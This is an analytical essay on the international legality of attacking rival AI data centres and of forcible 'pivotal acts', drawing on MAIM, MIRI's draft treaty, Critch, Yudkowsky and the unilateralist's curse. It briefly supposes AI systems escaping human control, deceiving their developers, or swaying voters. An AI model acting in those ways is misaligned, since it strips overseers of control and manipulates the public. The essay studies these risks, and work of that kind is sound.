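Precedents probably have more influence on governments that want to think of themselves as law-abiding. In early 2003 Blair suggested that Britain might disregard an "unreasonable" veto, much as defenders of the Kosovo war had argued. Goldsmith told him the law recognized no such exception. Just Security criticizes the Trump administration for relying, in the case of Venezuela, on a 1989 Justice Department memo that concluded American law lets a president override the UN Charter's ban on force. The United States invaded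 Panama later that year, and the General Assembly condemned the invasion, but the memo was still available 36 years later to a president who wanted to seize another foreign leader.

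## Applying the tests to an attack on another state's AI project

No government is known to have attacked another country's AI project to stop it from building superintelligence, but several people have proposed or predicted such attacks. They reason, much as Israel did before it bombed Osirak, that a rival is about to acquire something very powerful and that it will soon be too late to stop it.

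They fear that a government that controlled a superintelligence might use it to dominate every other country, or that the developers might lose control of the AI and it might disempower or kill people everywhere, including in the country that built it. These fears lead to different legal claims, because the first is about what a rival may choose to do and the second is about an accident.

### Who wants states to be ready to attack

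*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contains the best-known prediction about such attacks. The paper predicts that great powers would sabotage a rival's race towards superintelligence, because they would be in danger whether the rival kept or lost control of the system. A government that foresaw this sabotage would hold back. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War.

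In Hendrycks and colleagues' account, states would begin by spying and then secretly tamper with a rival's training runs, the long computations that produce AI models. If that failed, they might openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power, then bomb it, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing is probably unnecessary. To keep sabotage from turning into war, they want governments to build data centres far from cities, say in advance what would provoke them, and accept inspections.

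The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone, wants a treaty, and its researchers published a draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans the largest training runs and tracks the specialized chips used for them. Article XII would let any member take "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage and air strikes, on credible evidence that someone is working towards superintelligence or is about to start. The article also covers countries that never joined, and it cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter.

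Article XII has more safeguards than most governments have accepted for their own wars. A member may take Protective Actions only as a last resort and, except in emergencies, must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It must publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and it may not annex territory or seek regime change. An Executive Council reviews each action afterwards. But each member decides for itself whether to attack, and the council's first members would be the United States and China, whose own actions are the most likely to need review.

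Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had called for something similar in *TIME* magazine in 2023, when he wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Yudkowsky condemned such attacks and argued that they could not work because other companies would carry on. He wants force to come from states enforcing a publicly known ban, so that people can predict it and avoid it. If North Korea built a secret data centre with stolen chips, for example, he thinks the great powers should warn it to shut the centre down and, if it refused, bomb the centre with conventional weapons.

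Yudkowsky's distinction works well inside a country, where a legislature has made the rule, but predictability does not make force between states lawful. A country that never signed the treaty could avoid being bombed by obeying it, but any country that receives an ultimatum can also avoid attack by complying.

Jacob Stokes, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), is more concerned with preparation. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), he recommends that American officials rehearse a decision to block a Chinese effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at a wide variety of tasks. The rehearsal would include when and how to act. He has also said that American agencies should start working out what intelligence would justify extreme measures, including strikes on Chinese data centres. This is sensible whether or not one supports the strikes,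 because a government that has never asked what evidence it needs will probably settle for whatever it has. But the report also holds that AGI would not automatically make either country dominant, which weakens the case for attacking to prevent it.

### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Critics of the sabotage proposal mostly doubt that it would work. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually, so no single step clearly calls for a response. A rival may not be able to see how capable a system is. Developers can rebuild data centres or move the work elsewhere. The attacker also risks retaliation, and in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

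Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that deterrence can work without precise limits. Nobody knows exactly which cyberattack would bring an American nuclear response, and nobody has tried to find out. They do suggest one limit, the point at which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and each generation designs the next. They add that states will be tempted to attack such projects whatever anyone proposes, so it is better to agree on warnings and inspections beforehand.

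That is a good argument for warnings and inspections, but it doesn't show that the threats would succeed. MIRI researchers note in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that security at the leading projects would have to be good enough to keep out criminals and terrorists, yet poor enough to let rival governments in. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, splits the prediction into three steps and puts a rough probability on each:

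- 70% that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence
- 60% that China would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage
- 60% that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war

These probabilities multiply to about 25%. They are one researcher's guesses, but they show how a plausible story can be unlikely when several things have to go right.

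Both sides also tend to overlook the law on threats. Article 2(4) of the Charter bans both the threat and the use of force, and the International Court of Justice said in 1996 that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be. So if bombing a rival's data centre would be illegal, a policy of threatening to bomb it is illegal too.

### Two attacks on one data centre

Suppose Belmark is training a very large AI model at a data centre outside its capital, and Arvia fears the result will be a superintelligence. Arvia considers two plans. In one, its aircraft destroy the building, killing the thirty technicians on the night shift. In the other, its hackers corrupt the calculations, wasting months of work without damaging anything or hurting anyone.

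The air strike is plainly a use of force, even if it is quick and takes no territory.

The cyber operation probably isn't a use of force. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, by the American lawyers Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, concludes that poisoning an AI's training data would be unlikely to count as one. This is harder to argue if the operation causes physical damage. Many lawyers think that Stuxnet, the malicious software that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, was a use of force, although no state has said so. If Arvia's hackers shut off the cooling and burned out thousands of chips, Belmark could argue that this was a use of force too.

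Sabotage below the level of force can still breach the duty of non-intervention if it is coercive. According to Corn and Jensen, whether it is coercive depends on the intended outcome. An operation that secretly wastes Belmark's time might not breach the duty, while one meant to dictate Belmark's AI policy might. Sabotage meant as a deterrent may therefore be a breach, because deterrence means making the other government change its plans. Sabotage may also violate Belmark's sovereignty.

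### Whether training an AI can be an imminent attack

To justify the air strike as self-defence, Arvia has to point to an armed attack. Corn and Jensen think China's development of AI is "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack against the United States. They were writing about AI as a source of military and economic strength, and someone who believes in superintelligence would say they had missed the danger.

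Hendrycks and Khoja think the danger changes the answer. Political scientists at RAND, an American research institute, had called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because the state seeking total dominance is the one acting unilaterally. They have a moral point, since a government that builds something that might kill everyone is risking the lives of people who never agreed to it. If the system could also disable Arvia's nuclear deterrent, Arvia might have no chance to defend itself once Belmark decided to attack.

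The legal case for such an attack is the broad "last window" argument for striking at a future capability. Most states rejected that argument after the Osirak strike, and none of the European governments that sympathized with the 2026 attack on Iran claimed it was law. MIRI's draft stretches imminence even further, because Article XII allows force when a state "imminently intends" to start work towards superintelligence, which means that only the start of a research project has to be imminent.

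Fear of an accident is an even weaker basis for claiming self-defence. If Belmark's developers lose control of their system, Belmark has not attacked anyone. The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl spread radioactive fallout across Europe, and nobody called it an armed attack. Arvia would have a better claim once a runaway AI was shutting down its power grid, much as it would against an armed group operating from Belmark. By then, bombing one data centre might achieve nothing.

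How quickly the danger would develop also matters. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that fully automated AI research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to disrupt it. But that would also leave time to demand inspections or go to the Security Council. David Abecassis of MIRI thinks it might take only days or weeks. If he is right, Arvia would have to strike before the automated research began, when Arvia would have the least evidence that Belmark meant to start it.

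### Whether necessity could excuse the sabotage

The plea of necessity is meant for perils such as an accident that threatens everyone, but it does not excuse one state's use of force against another. Self-defence can justify force, but it requires an armed attack, and an accident is not one, so the air strike has no legal defence.

The cyber operation has a better chance if it stays below the level of force. Survival is an essential interest, and human extinction would be the gravest possible peril, but the peril would be hard to prove. Hungary lost its case over the Danube dams because it could show only that harm was possible, and the evidence on superintelligence is more disputed. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10%. They are right that no government would accept such odds from a nuclear power station. But Article 25 requires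 a state to establish the peril clearly, and an estimate for AI in general is weak evidence of the danger from one training run in Belmark.

Arvia must also show that sabotage was the only way. It could propose that both countries open their data centres to inspectors, or try to cut off Belmark's supply of chips. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the supply chains for the best AI chips are fragile enough for powerful states to block them for months or years. Refusing to sell chips is usually lawful, so their evidence that AI projects are easy to stop is also evidence that sabotage isn't the only way to stop them. Arvia could answer that Belmark already has all the chips it needs, but it would have to prove that too.

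Even then, the plea fails if the operation seriously harms one of Belmark's essential interests. Ruining a training run might not do that, but disabling a data centre that also handles hospital records could.

Real governments would have the most trouble with the condition that a state must not have contributed to the situation. Suppose Arvia has its own project and has spent two years boasting that it will get there first. Belmark may be hurrying because of Arvia. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing raises several catastrophic risks, including preventive war, and that one country's choice to race affects whether its opponents do. If they are right, a racing state has contributed substantially to the peril it cites, and its plea should fail.

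Arvia could say that it raced only because Belmark did, or that its own engineers are more careful. Belmark could make the first excuse too, and has no reason to believe the second. If Arvia sabotages Belmark and then keeps training its own AI, it gives everyone good reason to think that it wanted to win. The exception would be a state that planned to finish first and use its AI to stop everyone else, called a pivotal act, but it would have to defend that plan as well.

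The United States and China lead the field, so either would struggle to meet this condition. Russia would find it easier because it has no serious AI programme of its own, but that would not help it meet the other conditions. Delaney suggests that Russia may also have more reason to resort to sabotage because it cannot otherwise compete.

### Why MIRI's treaty cannot bind outsiders

A treaty creates duties only for countries that consent to it, a long-standing rule that the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties restates. If Belmark never joins, Arvia and its allies can agree among themselves not to regard the bombing of Belmark as aggression, but Belmark and every other outsider can still regard it as aggression.

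Citing Article 51 doesn't solve this. Arvia needs no treaty if self-defence already covers the strike, and a treaty cannot extend self-defence at Belmark's expense, because the UN Charter takes priority over other treaties.

Consent makes a difference among members. The African Union's founding treaty lets the union intervene in a member state to stop genocide or war crimes, although lawyers dispute whether such advance consent is enough without the Security Council's authorization. But under MIRI's draft, a state can still be attacked after it leaves, even though it must first give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large collections of AI chips.

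Scher and colleagues cite North Korea as a precedent because the UN imposed sanctions on it after it had withdrawn from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The sanctions applied despite the withdrawal because the Security Council ordered them under Chapter VII, which binds every UN member. Scher and colleagues' other precedents for Protective Actions include Stuxnet, which no government has officially admitted to, and the June 2025 strikes on Iran, which most international lawyers thought illegal.

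The better route is to ask the UN Security Council to impose the ban and authorize its enforcement. Both this and the treaty sound hopeless today, but if the United States and China ever agreed on MIRI's draft, they would already have removed two of the five possible vetoes. The draft mentions an appeal to the Council only as a step before an attack, and it lets members skip that step in an emergency.

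Supporters of the attack can fairly say that the law has a gap. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, finds that the Charter, the laws of war and international criminal law all do too little to regulate how states develop disruptive military technology in peacetime. Belmark can therefore probably build its system without breaking any rule, even though Arvia would break several by attacking to stop it. This is a strong reason to make new rules about AI, but it does not entitle Arvia to enforce them before they exist.

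### Data centres bombed in wartime

Data centres have already become military targets, though for a different reason. On 1 March 2026, at the start of the Iran war, drones struck three Amazon data centres in the Gulf, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain (Moffet and Travers, *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, 2026). *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, calls this the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres. By August, Iran and the United States had between them hit at least five data centres, one of them in Iran (Egypt Independent, *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*, 2026).

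Iran said it attacked the Bahrain site a second time, in July, because Amazon provides computing for American military intelligence. This is an argument under the laws of war. A lawyer quoted by The Intercept (2026) said that once a facility contributes effectively to military action, the whole building can, on the dominant view, become a lawful target, even if civilians also use it. The attacker must also expect a definite military advantage. UNIDIR found no public information showing whether the three sites hit in March were supporting military operations.

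None of this justifies an attack by Arvia, which is at peace with Belmark. As Just Security points out in its analysis of the Amazon strikes, the laws of war apply whether or not a state was entitled to use force. They determine which buildings Arvia may bomb during a war but give it no right to start one. Iran also never claimed to be preventing dangerous AI.

### How data centres differ from reactors

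Hendrycks and Khoja compare their proposal to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is difficult even for someone who approves of bombing reactors.

| | Reactors | AI data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Inspectors can measure nuclear material, though Syria hid a whole reactor | Large sites are hard to hide, but their purpose is hard to see |
| Civilian use | Electricity, research and medical isotopes | Anything from banking to hospital records, often in the same building |
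| Treaty rules | The Non-Proliferation Treaty and IAEA inspections | No comparable treaty or inspectorate |
| Recovery | Years to rebuild, though a state can switch to another method | Months or longer for the site, but the work can move elsewhere |
| Nuclear retaliation | Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons | The United States and China, the leading AI powers, both do |

The evidence on recovery is mixed. In September 2026, about six months after the first strikes, Amazon said it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that the sites were still out of action. So a few cheap drones can close a data centre for a long time. But these sites were in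 a war zone, where rebuilding is unattractive, and a government racing for superintelligence would try much harder to rebuild. It could also keep copies of a partly trained model elsewhere and resume training from them.

Once Belmark has finished its model, it can store copies in dozens of places, and no single air strike will destroy them all. This gives the attacker a reason to hurry, as the risk of fallout did at Osirak. The last window for a strike is therefore real in practice, but it closes long before anyone knows whether Belmark would have attacked.

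The most important difference is the risk of nuclear retaliation. Israel could bomb Iraq and Syria without risking its own destruction, whereas an American strike on a Chinese data centre, or a Chinese strike on an American one, would be a direct attack by one nuclear power on another. Putting data centres in remote places would reduce the deaths from a strike but might not reduce the anger much. *AI Security Priorities* (July 2026) urged Washington to commit itself to specific responses, such as sanctions, if anyone attacked American AI infrastructure. If Washington adopted that advice while planning strikes on Chinese data centres, it would be claiming a right that it denied to China. The proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues avoids this inconsistency because it leaves everyone's projects open to sabotage.

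### What happens when the intelligence is wrong

Before it attacks, Arvia has to work out which projects are dangerous, and even good intelligence can mislead it badly. Suppose its analysts are watching 1,000 suspected projects, and that 5% of them, or 50, really would produce a dangerous superintelligence. The analysts correctly flag 90% of those, which is 45. They also wrongly flag 10% of the 950 harmless ones, which is 95. That makes 140 flagged projects, of which only 45 are dangerous:

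45 ÷ (45 + 95) ≈ 32%

If Arvia attacked every project on the list, about two in three attacks would hit a harmless project, and five dangerous projects would continue. Harmless projects are so much more common than dangerous ones that even careful analysts with a small error rate will flag more harmless projects than dangerous ones.

The world has far fewer than 1,000 large AI projects, but the percentage would be the same for any number. It does depend on the 5%, which is invented. If half of the suspected projects were dangerous, 90% of the flagged ones would be dangerous. So two governments with identical intelligence can reach opposite conclusions if they started with different beliefs about AI.

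A second check helps a great deal. If inspectors as accurate as the analysts examined the 140 flagged projects, they would again flag about 40 dangerous projects and 10 harmless ones, raising the share of flagged projects that are dangerous to about 81%. This works only if the inspectors' mistakes are independent of the analysts'. In 2003, several countries' intelligence agencies wrongly agreed that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

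Someone who believes that superintelligence would kill everyone may think a 32% chance that the evidence is right is enough, since destroying two harmless data centres is far less bad than one extinction. This would be hard to answer if Arvia could only attack or do nothing. But Arvia can also ask for inspections, and each attack on a nuclear power could cause a catastrophe of its own. Every frightened government could also use this argument to justify attacking on evidence that is probably wrong, including Belmark, whose analysts may have flagged Arvia.

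Arvia might still call an air strike "illegal but legitimate", on the grounds that it would protect Belmark's own people along with everyone else. To be believed, Arvia would first have to stop its own training runs, publish what evidence it could, and offer Belmark the same inspections it would accept itself. If Belmark refused, that would not prove the project was dangerous, because governments also refuse inspectors to protect ordinary military and commercial secrets. But Arvia would have tried the main alternative to force, and other states would have more than its word to judge by.

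## Applying the tests to one actor using AI to bind everyone

Instead of attacking a rival's data centre, a developer could try to build powerful AI first and then use it to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. This is the best-known kind of pivotal act, a single action that changes the world enough to prevent an AI catastrophe. It would bind every country, including those that have never trained a large model, and most of the people affected would only hear about it afterwards.

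### Where the idea came from

The term "pivotal act" comes from people who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on the subject, defines pivotal acts as those that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The definition is deliberately strict, excluding even a cure for cancer, because researchers looking for grants could otherwise call almost any useful project pivotal. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* reports that some people have nonetheless stretched the term to cover anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades.

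Some pivotal acts would coerce nobody. One of Arbital's examples is running copies of human minds on computers at high speed, so that researchers could do decades of alignment work in a short time. Legal problems arise with acts that stop other people from building AI.

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) gives the usual example of such an act, in which an AI builds microscopic machines to find and "burn all GPUs", the chips that developers use to train AI. Yudkowsky said he didn't advocate this, but chose it to show roughly how powerful an AI would have to be to stop all the others.

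### The case for moving first

Defenders of a forcible pivotal act argue that a badly aligned AGI would kill everyone. One developer's caution can't prevent this, because the chips are widely available and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. Yudkowsky expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If the leader builds a safe system and does nothing with it, someone less careful will build an unsafe one. Treaties take years to negotiate, and any permanent member can block the Security Council. So, they conclude, the leader has to act during the short period when hardly anyone else has AGI.

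Defenders also have a good answer to the complaint that nobody consented. Suppose a company in Belmark is about to switch on a system that has a 10% chance of killing everyone. The people of Corland, which has no AI industry, never agreed to that risk. If Arvia could stop the company but doesn't, it leaves the decision to the company, so Arvia's inaction also imposes a choice on Corland.

Nobody has ever carried out a pivotal act, but this is a weak objection because, as a commenter on *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* notes, AGI would be new in world history.

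The weak point is the developer's trust in its own AI. Yudkowsky argues that an AI strong enough to stop all the others can't be safe merely because it is limited, and he thinks nobody is on course to align one. His argument therefore supports a pivotal act only by a developer that has solved alignment, which he expects no one to do. Researchers at MIRI now prefer a coordinated off switch and a halt to dangerous development, which *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* recommends over a US project to control AI development worldwide.

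### Critch's objections

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch agrees that AGI could cause extinction, and that one of the other projects probably would cause it if the world let them all continue. But he denies that the first developer must therefore be the one to stop them. He argues that a company will probably have capabilities that surprise people long before it has AGI, and that it can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who did not believe in the danger. Those outsiders could then help to regulate everyone.

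Critch also thinks merely planning a pivotal act does harm. Other developers will fear for their property and even their physical safety, so they will race harder and take more risks. The developer planning the act will need to hire people willing to attack competitors, who may come to distrust one another. A team that has waited years for its chance will feel pressure to use its AI before anyone can stop it. The AI may also be deceiving the team.

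Critch wants humanity to have ways of shutting down hardware that is running an out-of-control AI, but he objects to AI developers planning to build them. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* describes an "immune system" for the internet, with much better security and a network of devices that disable rogue computers with electromagnetic pulses. Many states and companies would each build part of it. Critch calls this a pivotal process.

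Yudkowsky objected in the replies to *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, asking who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence would be used against countries that refused to take part. These are fair questions, because forty governments can coerce the rest of the world just as one can. Another defender argued that extra steps would slow down the most careful developers while careless ones carried on. He or she compared such steps to American restrictions on Covid-19 tests early in the pandemic, which prevented some harm from bad tests but did much more harm by leaving people untested.

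Critch's proposal nevertheless has a large legal advantage over a pivotal act. A government may install shutdown devices on its own territory, require its own companies to accept them, and agree with other governments that they will do the same. Nobody breaks international law until someone disables a computer in a country that refused to take part. A pivotal act is imposed on every country without seeking its consent.

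Sharing control doesn't remove the danger of domination, though. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a successful global AI project could become powerful relative to any single member state.

### If the actor is a company

A company can't plead necessity under Article 25, because only states can. If it sabotaged chips around the world, it would have to answer to the courts of each country where it did damage. Many national legal systems have their own necessity defence, like the one available to the woman who broke down her neighbour's door, but a judge would decide whether it applied.

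International law generally doesn't treat a company's conduct as a state's. The Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) contains several exceptions, of which three matter most here:

- The state's law gives the company governmental powers, such as policing dangerous AI. The state is then responsible even if the company exceeds its instructions while using them.
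- The company acts on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control.
- The state acknowledges the company's act afterwards and adopts it as its own.

A state's control over another group's actions is hard to prove. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice required proof that the United States had effectively controlled the contras' particular operations before treating them as American acts. American money, weapons and training were not enough. A large military contract with an AI company would therefore not by itself make the company's actions those of the state.

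A government could more easily become responsible by adopting a company's act as its own. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and kept it going, and the International Court of Justice held that this had turned it into an act of the Iranian state. If a company stopped its rivals, a president's praise alone might not make the country responsible, but keeping the company's restrictions in force as national policy probably would.

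Foreign governments might not wait for a legal ruling. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military researchers saw the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company, as an extension of American power.

Even if the act is the company's alone, the company's home state has duties to other countries. In the Corfu Channel case, the Court held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Albania was responsible for failing to warn ships about the mines in its waters, although the Court never established who had laid them. This duty requires a state to take reasonable steps, which lawyers call due diligence, so a government that knew of the company's plan and did nothing would be in breach, while one that the company had deceived might not be.

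### If the actor is a state

A state that destroyed chips across the world would almost certainly be using force, which the plea of necessity does not excuse. Self-defence would not justify it either, because countries such as Corland have not attacked anyone. Necessity matters only for a milder act, such as spreading software that blocks large training runs without damaging anything. That would still violate the sovereignty of nearly every state by imposing a policy that each has the right to decide for itself. Consent from some governments would excuse the act only towards those states.

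Suppose Arvia spreads such software to prevent human extinction. It would face the usual difficulty of proving the peril and showing that there was no other way to avert it. As an AI developer, it may also have contributed to the danger. A pivotal act raises three further problems.

The act may seriously harm other states' essential interests. Survival matters more than the freedom to train large models, but to enforce the block, Arvia would need access to other countries' computers, including those that run banks and armies. A country whose computers work only with Arvia's permission has lost much of its independence, and it had no say in whether that loss was justified.

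The plea also lasts only as long as the peril. The peril from the *Torrey Canyon*'s leak ended when the oil was gone. The knowledge of how to build dangerous AI will not disappear, so Arvia could say every year that the peril continues.

Finally, there may be nobody left to judge the plea. The Court's rule that a state is "not the sole judge" of its own necessity has little practical value if no other government can safely disagree with Arvia.

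### Comparing a pivotal act with Kosovo

Arvia could still call its act "illegal but legitimate", as the Kosovo Commission called NATO's war. The comparison is unfavourable in several ways.

| | Kosovo, 1999 | A forcible pivotal act |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | One country | Every country |
| Reversibility | NATO could stop at any time, though it could not bring back the dead | Possibly permanent, if nobody else can ever build a comparable AI |
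| Actors agreeing | Nineteen governments | Perhaps one government, or the heads of one company |
| Open reasons | Public threats and explanations for months, though no full legal argument | Probably secret until it is done, because a warning would help others resist |
| Later review | A Security Council debate, court cases and an independent commission | Only what the actor allows |

The table leaves out the stakes, as a defender would point out. Saving eight billion people would justify far more than saving the people of Kosovo. But journalists could interview the refugees from Kosovo, whereas the evidence for an AI emergency might be a forecast by the actor's own researchers, or by its own AI.

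### Whether anyone could ratify it

Suppose Arvia follows Gross's model and openly admits breaking the law, and 170 members of the UN General Assembly then vote to approve the act. The same vote before the act would have been strong evidence of support. But by the time they vote, these governments depend on Arvia for the use of their own computers, and Arvia's AI may have written the arguments that persuaded their voters. Frightened governments would vote the same way as grateful ones, so outsiders could not tell from the result whether the support was sincere.

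Arvia might promise in advance not to abuse its position. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could make such a promise credible if AI gave it overwhelming power. Breaking a promise normally damages a state's reputation, but that matters less to a state that no longer needs anyone's cooperation. The leaders who made the promise may also change their minds or lose office. Spending heavily to prove good intentions doesn't work, because a state that planned to dominate the others would gladly spend as much.

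Patell and Guest see more promise in having the state hand over assets that it would lose if it broke its word. The state could also try to build AI systems that refuse to help it threaten other countries. But nobody can yet make an AI refuse reliably, rivals would struggle to check that it did, and the AI might help build a successor without the restriction. Patell and Guest think reassurance becomes easier if rivals doubt that AI could give anyone such dominance, but a pivotal act would remove that doubt.

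A later vote would therefore mean something only if the voters could still undo the act.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even an honest actor may be wrong about the emergency, and the more actors there are who can act alone, the more likely it is that one will do so by mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty well-meaning countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good, but the twentieth, the most optimistic, goes ahead and so decides for everybody.

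Suppose ten actors could each carry out a pivotal act that would in fact be a mistake, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it a good idea. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one acts is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Now suppose that nobody may act unless a second actor agrees. The chance that exactly one of the ten makes the mistake is 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹, or about 31.5%. An honest second opinion would prevent the action in those cases, lowering the chance of a mistaken action from 40.1% to about 9%.

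But their errors may not be independent. Ten developers might rely on the same flawed safety test, or ask similar AI systems for advice. In the extreme case, either all ten make the mistake or none does. The chance of a wrongful act is then only 5%, but a second opinion doesn't reduce it.

Actors' errors are probably partly shared and partly independent. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a shared flaw misleads all ten actors, and that otherwise each has an independent 3% chance of error. The chance that at least one acts wrongly is then about 28%, and requiring two to agree cuts it to about 5%. Even requiring all ten to agree would leave it at about 2%, because the shared flaw would mislead them all. Shared errors make the unilateralist's curse milder, but they also limit how much agreement can help. A second opinion is most useful when it comes from someone who used different evidence and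 gains nothing from the act.

Requiring too much agreement is also dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues treat the veto as the same problem in reverse, since one mistaken pessimist can block something good. If each of the Security Council's five permanent members had an independent 5% chance of wrongly opposing action in a real emergency, at least one would veto it about 23% of the time. This is a good argument against requiring unanimity. A majority vote largely avoids both problems, because one unusual opinion can't decide the result.

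If secrecy makes a vote impossible, an actor can still require stronger evidence before it acts. In one version of the model, with four actors, each should go ahead only if the benefit it estimates is at least as large as the typical error in its estimates.

The unilateralist's curse may apply even if, as a defender might argue, only one developer will be far enough ahead to act. Other developers may have held back because they thought such an AI too dangerous to build. Bostrom and colleagues point out that counting only those able to act over-represents people who liked the idea from the start.

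*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action on its historical record, and Bostrom and colleagues admit that more deference to the group might not have improved history. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American study of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably disapproved. Unlike a pivotal act, which takes a decision away from the public, Ellsberg's leak gave the public information and left it to decide what to do.

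Joseph Rotblat's case is closer. In 1939 Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realized that uranium might make an enormously powerful bomb, and at first he told nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was building one and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

Armstrong (2016) observes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that institutions usually catch individual mistakes. For example, a researcher can safely propose a risky drug because years of trials will follow. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and that future AI involves all three.

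### Limits that would make an emergency act easier to defend

Suppose Arvia discovers that a new training method produces AIs that escape human control, and developers in several countries are days away from using it. Arvia warns them, and some refuse to stop. It could use its own AI to block the method everywhere, within limits that follow from the tests above:

- It blocks only that method and leaves all other computing alone, since necessity can excuse no more than the peril requires.
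- The block ends automatically after sixty days unless others renew it. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would end an emergency action once the coalition verified that the threat had gone, but that leaves the timing to the side that acted.
- Arvia announces what it has done on the first day and publishes its evidence. It may need secrecy beforehand, but it has much less excuse for secrecy afterwards.
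- It destroys nothing, and other states hold the means to lift the block.
- A body that Arvia doesn't control reviews the evidence and votes on any renewal.
- Arvia compensates the developers and countries that lose money, so that they don't have to pay for its judgement.

Governments would have to choose the reviewers before an emergency, while they could still choose freely. The lawyer Jon Truby has proposed a UN-backed plan with agreed warning signs, shutdown measures and a single authorized channel for containment. He also warns, according to the Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, that it would be dangerous for countries or companies to react separately.

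These limits wouldn't make the block lawful, but they would make it much less like a seizure of power. The most important limit is that others can lift the block, because otherwise the promise to stop, the review and the later vote would all depend on Arvia's goodwill.

Defenders of pivotal acts reasonably object that if others can lift the block, a reckless government may do so, and everyone may die. A sixty-day pause also isn't pivotal in Arbital's strict sense, because the danger returns when it ends. Arvia can't settle the matter for good and also leave everyone free to reverse its decision. To justify a permanent block, Arvia would have to be almost certain that its AI is safe and that no other government will act responsibly, and the unilateralist's curse is a reason to distrust anyone who feels that certain. The pause would at least give other governments time to check the evidence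 and set up a shared system like the one Critch wants. If they wasted that time, Arvia would have a stronger case that no institution could act in time.
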